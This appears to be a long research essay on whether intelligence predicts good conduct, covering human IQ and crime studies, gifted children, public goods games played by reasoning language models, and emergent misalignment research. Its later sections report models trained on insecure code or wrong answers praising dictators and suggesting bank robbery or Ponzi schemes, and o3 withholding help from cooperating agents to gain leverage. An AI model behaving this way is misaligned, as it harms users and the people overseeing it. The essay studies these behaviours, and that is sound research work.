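Between IQs of 70 and 130, the curves never differ by more than about 0.01. If a researcher tested 10,000 people with an IQ of exactly 130, chance alone would make their average conduct uncertain by about that much. At an IQ of 400, one curve predicts extremely good conduct, another fairly good conduct and the third extremely bad conduct. King and Zeng stress that choosing a model more carefully can't solve this problem, because there is no evidence far from the data to guide the choice. Only new data, a better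 theory or a more modest question can help.

### The shape of the curve among Swedes and Finns

Within the human range, data suggest that the shape of the relationship between intelligence and conduct differs from one kind of conduct to another. Elinder and Erixson found that giving, voting and ownership of eco-friendly cars rose at every step of the nine-point Swedish scale. Men with the top score were more than twice as likely to give to charity as men with the middle score. Giving therefore rose more over the upper half of the scale than over the lower half, rather than levelling off.

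Crime can't keep falling in a straight line as intelligence rises. The share of Swedish men with a conviction for violence fell from 20 per cent in the lowest intelligence category to 1 per cent in the highest, an average drop of about 2.4 percentage points from one category to the next. Another drop of that size would take the share below zero.

The top Swedish category also reveals little about extremely intelligent people, because it includes everyone with an IQ above 126. If scores follow a bell curve, 4.15 per cent of men are in that category but only 0.135 per cent have an IQ above 145:

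0.135 ÷ 4.15 = 0.033

Only about one man in 30 in the top category would be that intelligent, so these men's generosity could fall sharply without changing the category's average much.

*Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort* (Joseph Schwartz and colleagues, 2015) examines the shape of the relation between intelligence and crime among Finnish men born in 1987. It compares their scores on verbal, mathematical and spatial tests with nine measures of offending from official records. The relation was mostly linear, with some curvature at both ends. According to James Thompson's *Dull minds and criminal acts* (2015), the study covered 21,513 men, and those in the bottom three of nine score categories were 3.6 times as likely to have a felony conviction by age 21 as those in the top three.

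The lowest scorers often offended slightly less than men one step above them. Stewart-Williams writes in *Smarter People Commit Less Crime* that the decline in offending seemed to stop or even reverse a little at the top. But the top Finnish category combines clever men with brilliant ones, and the records cover only ages 15 to 21, before many of the crimes that require a career, such as embezzlement, take place.

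A relation can level off unexpectedly within the human range. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* reports that among 59,000 Swedish men, average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then stayed at one standard deviation above the mean. The best-paid 1 per cent scored slightly worse than the men just below them. These figures show the average ability at each wage, not the average wage at each level of ability. Still, someone who had seen only the lower salaries would have expected the best-paid men to be much cleverer than they were.

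### Offenders with very high IQs

*Criminal Genius* (Oleson, 2016) compared 465 people with an average IQ of 148.7, above the range that most studies cover, with 756 people whose average was 115.4. Both groups answered a questionnaire about 72 offences, from abusing privileges at work to homicide. For 50 of the 72, a larger share of the high-IQ group said they had committed the offence. That group also reported more offences per person.

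This looks like a reversal of the usual pattern, but the way Oleson found his participants could explain it. According to Quartz's *Why do highly intelligent people commit crimes*, most of the high-IQ group belonged to a society for people with exceptional scores. The rest came from elite universities and, in a few cases, from prisons. The comparison group consisted of distance-learning students and included no prison sample. Suppose, to invent some figures, that prisoners made up 5 per cent of the high-IQ group and that all of them had committed a serious assault, compared with 4 per cent of everyone else. The group's rate would be:

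0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 4 = 8.8 per cent

That is more than double the rate in the comparison group, although intelligence made no difference. People who join a high-IQ society may also differ from others with the same scores. Oleson had to rely on some participants' own reports of their IQ and estimate other participants' IQs from their education or occupation.

The link between IQ and offending also depends on the kind of offence. The share of people who admitted to at least one white-collar offence rose by about 3 percentage points for each ten-point band of IQ. These offences included copying copyrighted material, misreporting income on a tax form and trading on privileged information. Part of the rise may reflect better jobs, which can give people access to privileged information.

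The register studies count only convictions, so they may miss more of the crimes committed by very clever people. In *Self reported violent offending among subjects genius level IQ*, the high-IQ group reported more violent offences and more arrests than the comparison group but fewer convictions. This may be because very clever offenders are better at avoiding conviction, perhaps with the help of expensive lawyers. Stewart-Williams accepts that very clever people are probably better at escaping arrest, but thinks they appear less often in crime statistics mainly because they commit fewer crimes.

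Oleson's study can't overturn the Finnish one, because few of its participants had below-average scores and it mainly compares clever people with very clever ones. But it gives some reason to doubt that conduct keeps improving at the top of the range.

### Are gifted children exceptionally moral?

Many people believe that the brightest children are also the kindest, and some writers extend this belief to machines. In *Solace*, Alan D. Thompson (2025) draws on his years advising the families of prodigies to argue that a century of research on gifted children should comfort people who fear superintelligence. His evidence includes Lewis Terman's study of more than 1,500 very bright American children, published in 1925. The average nine-year-old in that study scored as well as a typical fourteen-year-old on tests of trustworthiness and moral stability.

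If that result is right, the children were ahead of their age, but this doesn't mean they would develop further than other children eventually do. Typical fourteen-year-olds are also not exceptionally virtuous. The tests are doubtful too. Fair and Fasko (2025), in *Intelligence and Moral Development*, examined a 1941 paper that relied heavily on Terman's work and found no description of the tests of moral character and no figures on their reliability. They also describe a later study in which older children of average intelligence did better than younger, brighter ones on two of four measures of moral judgement.

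Researchers often choose participants for studies of the gifted in ways that favour the expected result. Teachers who nominate pupils for a special programme may prefer the well-behaved ones. At least one checklist for identifying gifted children includes concern for justice and fairness among its 25 signs, so children selected with it will tend to care about justice whatever their IQ.

The evidence is better for moral reasoning than for conduct. *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, a systematic review, found 21 studies of moral development in gifted young people. The gifted participants mostly did better than their peers at moral reasoning and judgement, in one study by more than a standard deviation. But many researchers used the Defining Issues Test, in which people read a dilemma and rate the considerations that bear on it. Scores depend heavily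 on verbal ability, while formal education and social maturity account for 30 to 50 per cent of their variation. According to the review, children who reason well about an invented dilemma also won't necessarily behave better in the playground.

The psychologists Beißert and Hasselhorn found no such link when they used a test with less language in it. For *Individual Differences in Moral Development*, they gave 129 German children aged six to eight a picture-based intelligence test and asked them to respond to four stories in which a child stole sweets, hid someone's property, picked on another child or refused to share. The children's intelligence scores did not correlate with their moral reasoning or with the guilt they expected the wrongdoer to feel.

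With 129 children, though, a true correlation of 0.1 could easily be missed. The sample also had few children with below-average scores, which makes any correlation harder to find. Fair and Fasko report scores from 82 to 145, with an average of 112.4 in the ordinary schools and 122.3 in the programmes for gifted children. They also object that reasoning about pictures is only one part of intelligence.

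Alan Thompson discusses one exception to his rule, the bomber Ted Kaczynski, who had an IQ of 167. He attributes Kaczynski's crimes to trauma, particularly a week in hospital at nine months old that left him limp and unresponsive. Nobody can know whether that week mattered. But if such a week can make a brilliant person cruel, then intelligence isn't enough to make anyone good. Its effect on behavior would also depend on a normal human childhood, which a machine does not have.

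### Why AI systems have no place on the IQ scale

Even a reliable curve for humans would help only if we knew where to place a machine on it. An IQ score is a rank among people. Someone with an IQ of 130 did better than about 98 per cent of people their age. If scores follow a bell curve, one person in 76 billion would have an IQ of 200, and only about a ninth that many people are alive. Nobody could calibrate a test at that level, so the last rows of the table of curves describe scores that no tester could measure.

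A deeper difficulty is that a test score may not mean the same thing for a language model as for a person. A vocabulary test is evidence of a person's general ability because people who know many words also tend to reason well and remember a lot. A language model may know every word in the dictionary because it was trained on the dictionary, and it may have been trained on the test too. It may do far better or far worse at tasks that usually go with a large vocabulary in people.

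Alan Thompson's comparison illustrates the problem. He assigns approximate IQs to three language models and lists their scores on the Defining Issues Test beside human scores.

| Who took the test | IQ given by Thompson | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 155 | 55.68 |
| Gifted boy, "Jonathon" | 170 | 50 |
| Gifted boy, "Fred" | 163 | 48 |
| GPT-3.5 | 147 | 47.41 |
| Average university student | 115 | 44.1 |
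| GPT-3 | 115 | 29.84 |
| Average high-school student | 100 | 28.7 |

Thompson takes this as a sign that ethics improves with intelligence in machines as it does in people. But he also writes that GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its score is slightly above that of the average high-school student, who presumably was not guessing. The same score can therefore come from a teenager's immature reasoning or from no reasoning at all, and psychologists have decades of experience interpreting it only in people. GPT-4's high scores show that it could recognise a principled argument, which is moral competence in Myers and Everett's sense, but not whether it would act on the principle when that meant giving something up.

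### How people treat animals

People differ from chickens in ability far more than they differ from each other, so how humans treat animals is the closest evidence we have of behavior across a very large gap in ability. McCluskey's *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* proposes our treatment of cats and chickens as possible analogies for how a much more capable being might treat humans.

The same family may pay a vet hundreds of dollars to treat its cat and then buy the cheapest chicken in the supermarket. The family's intelligence is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. People want company from a cat and cheap meat from a chicken, and many won't pay a few dollars more for chicken from a kinder farm.

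McCluskey's impression is that wealth has done more than intelligence to improve the treatment of animals. This would be hard to test from history, because wealth, schooling and scientific knowledge have risen together, and any of them could have caused a change. Wealth also harms animals, because richer people can afford to eat more meat. Intelligence has likewise both helped and harmed them, by giving humans veterinary medicine and factory farming. In the multiplicative toy model, we would expect this mix from an agent that cares a lot about some animals and hardly at all about others.

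Optimists can reply that humans are still learning. Elinder and Erixson cite the philosopher Peter Singer, who suggested in 1981 that ethical reasoning may be a side effect of highly developed intelligence. People who live together have to defend their conduct with reasons that others can accept. They won't persuade anyone else by saying that an action benefits themselves, but they might by saying that it prevents suffering. Anyone who accepts that reason will find it hard to explain why the suffering of a foreigner, or of a pig, doesn't count. On this view, as people think more consistently, they widen their moral circle, the set of beings whose interests they take into account. The abolition of slavery and laws against cruelty to animals fit this pattern.

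The essayist Gwern Branwen, whom McCluskey cites, disputes at length that the circle has consistently widened. Many societies, for instance, recognised duties to dead ancestors that few Europeans now feel. McCluskey himself thinks practical costs and benefits have driven most of the expansion and principled altruism has played only a modest part. He also points out that hardly anyone wants to include pet rocks, so a larger circle isn't always better.

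Being inside the circle may not be enough either. McCluskey's essay gives the example of children, whose freedom to wander has shrunk during his lifetime. Their parents love them but treat them a little like zoo animals, keeping them safe at the expense of their happiness. He finds it easy to imagine an AI treating people the same way.

Singer identifies a way intelligence could improve conduct, but his argument works only on people who already want to be able to justify themselves to others, as most do. Chickens, however, can't demand a justification or retaliate, and thousands of years of human cleverness have not stopped people from mistreating them.

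This single case is too weak to support a gloomy forecast. Chickens did not design humans or choose which humans reproduced, whereas people choose how to train an AI. People can also explain what they want and may be able to withhold things an AI needs.

### Two kinds of distance from the human data

An artificial mind can be far from the human data because it is much more capable than any person, because it is built differently, or both. Bostrom discusses a digital copy of a particular human brain, which might inherit the person's motives and keep some of them even if engineers later made it superintelligent. Evidence about people would be relevant to such a copy, though Bostrom warns that copying or enhancement could corrupt its values. By contrast, the human relation between ability and conduct need not apply at all to an AI with ordinary human abilities but no social motives.

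For minds that are distant in both respects, the human correlation is almost useless as a guide. How much this should change someone's expectations depends on how much weight they gave the correlation before. Suppose someone starts with even odds that superintelligent machines will behave well, and thinks the human pattern is twice as likely to exist if they will as if they won't. Learning of the pattern raises their odds to two to one, or 67 per cent. If they then realise that shared human motives and conditions would produce the same pattern in either case, they should go back to 50 per cent. They have no reason to go lower, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't give them one, because it concerns only which minds are possible.

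A better forecast would need data from artificial agents themselves. If conduct improved with capability across a series of similar models, that would be fair evidence about the next model in the series. It would be much weaker evidence about a model many times more capable, or one trained differently.

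## Reasoning language models in public goods games

There is no quick way to raise a person's intelligence, but AI developers can do something a little like that with language models. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers, and in some models the user can switch this reasoning on or off. Reasoning makes models much better at mathematics and planning, so if intelligence itself produced good behaviour, reasoning should also make them more cooperative.

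Two studies from 2025 found that reasoning models cooperated less. Later studies of newer models suggest that reasoning often makes little difference and sometimes makes a model more cooperative.

### Why giving nothing pays

A *public goods game* is like a prisoner's dilemma for a group. Suppose four players each receive 20 tokens and decide privately how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four, whatever each of them gave. If a player gives c tokens and the whole group, including that player, gives C, the player ends the round with:

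20 − c + (1.6 × C) ÷ 4

| | The other three give 20 each | The other three give nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Player gives 20 | 32 | 8 |
| Player gives nothing | 44 | 20 |

Each token in the pot grows to 1.6, but the player who gave it gets back only a quarter of that, or 0.4 tokens. The giver therefore loses 0.6 tokens for each token given, whatever the others do, so a selfish player gives nothing. If all four players reason like this, each ends up with 20 tokens instead of the 32 they would have if everyone gave everything. Economists use the term *free-rider* for a player who takes a share of the pot without contributing.

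### GPT-4o and written reasoning

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o play a one-round public goods game. Each player started with 100 points, and points put into the pot were doubled. The model could contribute all its points or none, and it contributed them in 96 of 100 trials. When Li and Shirado made it write out a series of reasoning steps before deciding, most of the generosity disappeared with five or six steps. With 15 steps, the model contributed only 33 per cent of the time.

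In another version, GPT-4o was asked to reflect on its answer and respond again, which reduced giving by 58 per cent. This is weaker evidence, because asking a model to answer again can suggest that its first answer was wrong.

They also compared four pairs of models, each pair from one developer, in six games, three of which measured giving. In the simplest of these, the *dictator game*, the model divided 100 points between itself and a partner who had no say. The table lists the result without reasoning, followed by the result with reasoning.

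| Models | Points given away in the dictator game | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Gave in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50 → 42 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47 → 30 | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 49 → 28 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → same model with extended thinking | 41 → 32 | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

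Models gave less with reasoning in every pair. But DeepSeek V3 hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning, so a model can behave selfishly without explicit reasoning.

The other three games measured how willing the models were to give up points to punish unfair players. When a player had taken points from somebody else, GPT-4o punished that player in 98 per cent of trials, and o1 did so in 59 per cent. But with reasoning, the DeepSeek and Claude models punished more in some games and less in others.

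Finally, Li and Shirado had groups of four play ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o gave almost every time and gained 3,932 points, while groups of o1 gave about 20 per cent of the time and gained 740. These figures seem to be a group's total gain over keeping everything, which can't exceed 4,000. In groups with two of each model, 57.5 per cent of players gave in the first round, but the share later settled below half. The o1 players earned more than the GPT-4o players in the same group, yet the more o1 players a group had, the less it earned. Customers who compared the two models within a mixed group would choose o1, and if they all did, they would all earn less.

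### Groups that could reward and punish

People often keep a public goods game going by punishing free-riders. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same opportunity. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and contributions to the pot were multiplied by 1.6. At the start of every round, each agent chose between two groups with separate pots. In one, the *sanctioning institution*, members could spend up to 20 extra tokens on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent either gave another member one token or took away three. The other group had no rewards or punishments.

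Punishment creates a second dilemma, because everyone benefits if free-riders start giving, but only the punisher pays.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Average gift, out of 20 | Chose the sanctioning institution | Gave 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 14.9 | 59% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 98% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 98% | 0% |
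| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 70% | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 43% | 7% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 48% | 51% |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 28% | 69% |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues distinguish four patterns of behaviour over time. The four models without reasoning became more cooperative or stayed highly cooperative. Groups of o1-mini gave less and less until they gave nothing. At low and medium reasoning effort, o3-mini kept giving about the same amount, often 10 tokens, whatever the others did. o1-preview and o3-mini at high reasoning effort swung between giving and free-riding.

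People in an earlier experiment with the same design gave 18.3 tokens on average, about as much as Llama. They punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse. Among the models, the high-effort o3-mini agents had the highest ratio of punishments to rewards, and they earned 37 tokens a round. They would have earned 40 if nobody had given or punished, so the punishments seem to have removed more tokens than cooperation added. The 37-token figure comes from a single run, as does the figure for o1-preview.

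The table also contains a result that doesn't fit the paper's title. When o3-mini reasoned for longer, it gave more.

### Do newer models still free-ride?

Many newer reasoning models defect, but so do models without reasoning. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instructed six models to maximise their own points in one-round games, including a three-player public goods game. The newer models nearly always defected, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so with its reasoning on or off. Only the old GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, but in the public goods game it kept its points about 80 per cent of the time.

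Players given the same selfish instruction cooperated more when Tewolde and colleagues changed the rules. They achieved 7 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation under the original rules, 59 per cent when they played repeatedly with the same partner, and about 80 per cent when they could sign contracts to pay each other for cooperating.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, argue that reasoning makes models more sensitive to incentives rather than less cooperative. Their agents were also told to be self-interested. Each could give up a small amount to provide a partner with a larger benefit, but never met the same partner twice. When agents had no way to build a reputation, the reasoning models never gave. When recipients could gossip publicly about how others had treated them, DeepSeek-V3.1 in its thinking mode gave every time, OpenAI's o4-mini 98 per cent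 of the time, and the other two reasoning models about 70 per cent. In games with a known last round, where a good reputation eventually becomes worthless, reasoning models mostly refused to give even with gossip, while some models without reasoning kept giving.

In the Warwick experiments, human players with high test scores cooperated when future rounds made it worthwhile. Newer language models also cooperate readily with a partner who cooperates. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. With a generous partner, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated in 91 per cent of rounds on average, compared with about 74 per cent for older models without reasoning. With an exploitative partner, the newer models cooperated in 18 per cent of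 rounds.

The comparison with people also has limits. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that people typically cooperate in 20 to 50 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas, while every model tested either cooperated far more often or never cooperated. People also usually give less as a public goods game is repeated, but ten of the eleven models did not reproduce this decline.

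### The same model with more reasoning

GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than reasoning. OpenAI trained them differently, and the training data or the methods used to make them helpful could have affected how much they give. A fairer comparison uses one model and changes only how much it reasons.

| Model | Game | Less or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 15 written steps | One-round public goods | 96% | 33% |
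| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | One-round public goods | 99% | 93% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Ten cooperation games | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ten cooperation games | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 without gossip | Giving to strangers | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with gossip | Giving to strangers | 94% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low and high effort | Public goods with sanctions | 9.3 tokens | 12.6 tokens |

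GPT-4o is the only model with a large drop, and it was not trained to reason in this way. The figures for Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash come from Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which tested 25 models on games including three public goods games. The differences for Haiku and Flash are both well within the margin of error. Affonso also found that DeepSeek R1 cooperated slightly more than V3, while Li and Shirado found the opposite.

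Across Affonso's 25 models, the cooperation rate ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation rate than its reasoning ability was. A model's record in one experiment may not carry over to another. Llama-3.3-70B was the most generous model in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' earlier study, where it played only with copies of itself. In Affonso's study, it cooperated only 20 per cent of the time, and did so more often after its partner had defected than after its partner had cooperated.

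Prompted reasoning doesn't have a consistent effect either. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a small Llama model defected in almost every round without any reasoning, and that writing out a chain of thought did not reliably stop larger models from cooperating.

### Following orders or following a textbook?

A model might keep its points because it takes the prompt as an order to win. Tewolde and Zhu explicitly gave that order, so an agent that gave points for the sake of others would have disobeyed it. Li and Shirado gave no such order. They described the rules in their prompt and said that everything else, including preferable strategies, was uncertain. But in at least one trial, when GPT-4o wrote out its own reasoning steps, it included a step to make sure it served its self-interest, which was not a goal in the prompt.

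GPT-4o's results in the two studies fit this explanation. With written reasoning, it gave 33 per cent of the time under Li and Shirado's neutral prompt and about 20 per cent under Tewolde and colleagues' instruction to maximise its points. In both games a player got back half of what they gave, though the number of players differed. The selfish instruction seems to have made little difference, perhaps because GPT-4o already acted as if it had a similar instruction once it began to reason.

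Models are also trained on a lot of game theory, in which the standard answer to a one-round dilemma is to defect. The agents whose cooperation collapsed in *Corrupted by Reasoning* may have treated the game as an exam question. They were much more likely than the cooperative agents to mention a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

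Newer models respond to a game's payoffs rather than just repeating the textbook answer to a familiar game. De Melo and colleagues tested this with a *harmony game*, which has the same layout as a prisoner's dilemma but payoffs that make cooperation the better choice for each player, whatever the other does. The newer models always cooperated, while the older ones did so only about 60 per cent of the time. A model that was only repeating the textbook answer to the prisoner's dilemma should have defected. The newer models could still be applying textbook reasoning correctly to the payoffs.

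Neither explanation easily accounts for the results of *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), in which agents share a cooperative objective and lose nothing by helping. OpenAI's o3 nevertheless used words such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times in its private reasoning. The paper concludes that the least cooperative models withheld help deliberately rather than through misunderstanding. Such a model may have learned to treat other agents as competitors, although its written reasoning may not accurately reflect how it made its decisions.

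### Do people give less when they stop to think?

Li and Shirado borrowed their title from a 2012 study by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak, who found that people gave more in a public goods game when they decided quickly. In one experiment, people who had to decide within ten seconds gave more than those who had to wait at least that long. Rand and colleagues suggested that people's first impulse is to cooperate, because cooperation usually benefits them in daily life, and that reflection lets them notice when it doesn't.

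In 2017 Samantha Bouwmeester and colleagues combined 21 attempts to repeat that experiment. People under time pressure gave 0.37 percentage points less than the others, compared with 8.6 points more in the original. About two-thirds of those under time pressure had missed the deadline. When they were left out, the time-pressure group gave 10 points more than the others, as expected. But that comparison is misleading because it removes nearly all the slow deciders from only one group, and people who take longer may be less inclined to give.

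Other experiments have tried to make people rely more on intuition by, for example, tiring them or telling them to trust their feelings. Rand's 2016 review of 67 studies found that such methods increased giving where a selfish player had no reason to give, but not where giving could benefit the player later. That would match the behaviour of some language models, but given the failed replications, the resemblance between people and GPT-4o is weak evidence that the two have anything in common. Being in a hurry also doesn't make a person less intelligent, so we could infer little about more intelligent people from even a reliable effect of haste.

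### What a model's choices in a game can tell us

Adding reasoning sharply reduced cooperation in GPT-4o and hardly changed it in most of the newer models, which is good evidence that intelligence doesn't directly make every agent behave better. The results fit better with the idea that reasoning helps an agent pursue whatever goal it has, or thinks the prompt has given it. The reasoning models that Zhu and colleagues tested never gave without gossip, when giving could not serve that goal, but gave most of the time when gossip meant that it could.

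A direct effect could still exist in agents that already care about others, as in the multiplicative toy model. Reasoning is also only one part of ability, and larger models may differ from smaller ones in other ways. Affonso's data allow a rough comparison of models of different sizes from the same developer, similar to the comparison of Swedish brothers. The table shows how often each model cooperated after its partner had just cooperated.

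| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 (Haiku, Sonnet, Opus) | 69% | 89% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 (Nano, Mini, full) | 35% | 63% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 (Flash, Pro) | 84% | | 78% |

In two of the three families, larger models repaid cooperation more reliably. The comparison is imperfect because most of the larger models played only scripted partners, while the smaller ones also played each other. Repaying a partner can also be selfish, as it was for the Warwick students. In the last of ten rounds, when cooperating could no longer bring a later reward, GPT-4.1 cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated 56 per cent. GPT-4.1 apparently cooperated earlier in order to gain in later rounds. Claude may have learned in training to value fairness, or it may just not have taken into account that the game was ending.

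When a model keeps its points in a public goods game, nobody loses anything and the model can't spend them. A model that free-rides in the game might still share readily in its ordinary work, just as a person who bluffs at poker may still return a lost wallet. A model could also recognise the game as a test of character and share more than it would in ordinary work. Researchers could learn more by hiding the dilemma inside a real task. For example, several agents working for different users could draw on one computing budget, and researchers could measure how much each agent left for the others with its reasoning on and off.

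## Language models that learn character from human writing

A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing. In that writing, someone who explains things carefully is often honest too, and someone who brags about cheating a customer is often unpleasant in other ways. A model that learned these combinations could reproduce the human link between ability and good conduct without any of the causes that produced it in people, such as a childhood or inborn sympathy. This is probably the best reason to expect the link to carry over to machines.

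However, writing does not accurately record how people differ. Anglim and colleagues found no correlation between intelligence and agreeableness, whereas Myers and Everett found that people expect intelligent agents to be moral. Authors who expect this will tend to make their intelligent characters moral. But fiction also has many intelligent villains. A model could therefore learn a stronger or weaker link between intelligence and morality than the one that exists in people.

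### Learning to write in character

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next word in books, web pages, code and other text. In *post-training*, developers adjust the model so it answers questions the way they want.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that pretraining teaches a model to imitate characters. In its example story, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story well, a model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. It learns to do this for real people, fictional villains and robots in films. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, which users talk to.

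*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a *persona* as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. According to the paper, post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, so the Assistant may inherit values nobody chose.

Marks and colleagues suggest a way to predict the effect of any training example, which is to ask what sort of character would give that answer. Training on the answer should make the Assistant more like that character, much as evidence changes a detective's mind about a suspect. Suppose, to invent some figures, that the odds of the Assistant being a saboteur rather than a careful programmer start at 1 to 999. A saboteur puts a security flaw in half of all programs, and a careful programmer in 1 per cent. Each flawed program then multiplies the odds by:

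0.5 ÷ 0.01 = 50

After two flawed programs, the odds are 2,500 to 999, a probability of 71 per cent. But if the user had asked for a flawed program to use in a class on security, a careful programmer would supply one as readily as a saboteur, so the odds would not change. Real models change much more slowly, over thousands of examples, so the calculation is a guide only to the direction of the change.

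### Insecure code and wrong answers

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues reported that narrow training could have this kind of broad effect. They trained several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code. According to Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), such a model begins to praise dictators and recommend crimes when answering questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues used the term *emergent misalignment* for broad bad behaviour that appears after training on narrow bad examples.

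The rate depended heavily on the questions. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on one set of eight questions, but 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues had selected the eight because they produced interesting behaviour.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not arise when Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, or on insecure code that the user requested for educational purposes. The educational examples contained nearly the same code but changed the apparent intention of the assistant that wrote it, so the code itself can't explain the difference.

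In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect beyond programming. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, with correct and incorrect answers. Training GPT-4o on incorrect answers in any one field made it broadly misaligned, but training it on correct answers did not. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives an example in which a user needed money quickly. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

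Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by rewarding it when it gave wrong answers. It too became misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona". The reward was a number that didn't describe any character, so the model had probably learned about such characters before this training.

### Looking for the character inside the model

To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate patterns, called features. They looked for features that became more active after the harmful training, then added or subtracted each one while the model was answering. They narrowed about 2.1 million features to ten that strongly controlled misalignment.

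The most powerful feature was the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a Nazi war criminal or a villain in fan fiction. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Several of the other features were active on sarcasm. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, found that the harmful training had also weakened a feature associated with the ordinary helpful Assistant. Restoring that feature brought misalignment below 1 per cent.

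The misalignment was easy to reverse. After training on only 120 examples of secure code, the insecure-code version of GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.1 per cent of the time. With the same number of examples of correct health advice instead, the rate was 0.5 per cent. Training on good answers in one field apparently restored good conduct in others. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) attributes much of the quick recovery in its own experiments to differences in the length of the training answers, so a quick recovery may not always reflect a change of character.

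### Does a change of character explain it?

Nadaf contrasts two explanations of why such narrow training has broad effects. One is that the model treats bad work as evidence about whoever produced it and revises its picture of the Assistant. The other is that training changes whatever parts of the model help with the narrow task, and some of those parts happen to affect everything else.

Nadaf had the language model Qwen2.5-14B read the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as careful. Before any harmful training, the difference in the model's internal activity between the two readings was similar for four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf blocked this pattern throughout harmful training, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the reckless pattern to the model without harmful training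 made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned.

This is good evidence that a general representation of recklessness existed before the harmful training and contributed to its effects. But blocking that representation also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad habit, so the result could partly mean that the model learned less. Nadaf's model had also already gone through post-training, so it is unclear where the pattern came from. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They searched a million web documents for text that activated the features responsible for misalignment in four open models, and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

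The effect of bad examples on a model also depends on how they are presented. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put eight examples of harmful advice in a model's prompt, without training the model on them. About a third of the model's later answers were misaligned when the examples appeared as the assistant's own earlier answers, compared with about 1 per cent when the same text appeared as documents. A character explanation predicts this difference, because a document by somebody else is poor evidence about the Assistant's character.

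Other findings fit that explanation less well. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how closely each test question resembled the harmful training examples in the original model's internal representations. Answers tended to be less evil when the question was more distant from those examples, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. Rewriting the same training content in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, roughly halved the effect. They found no such pattern when they told a model to play an evil character.

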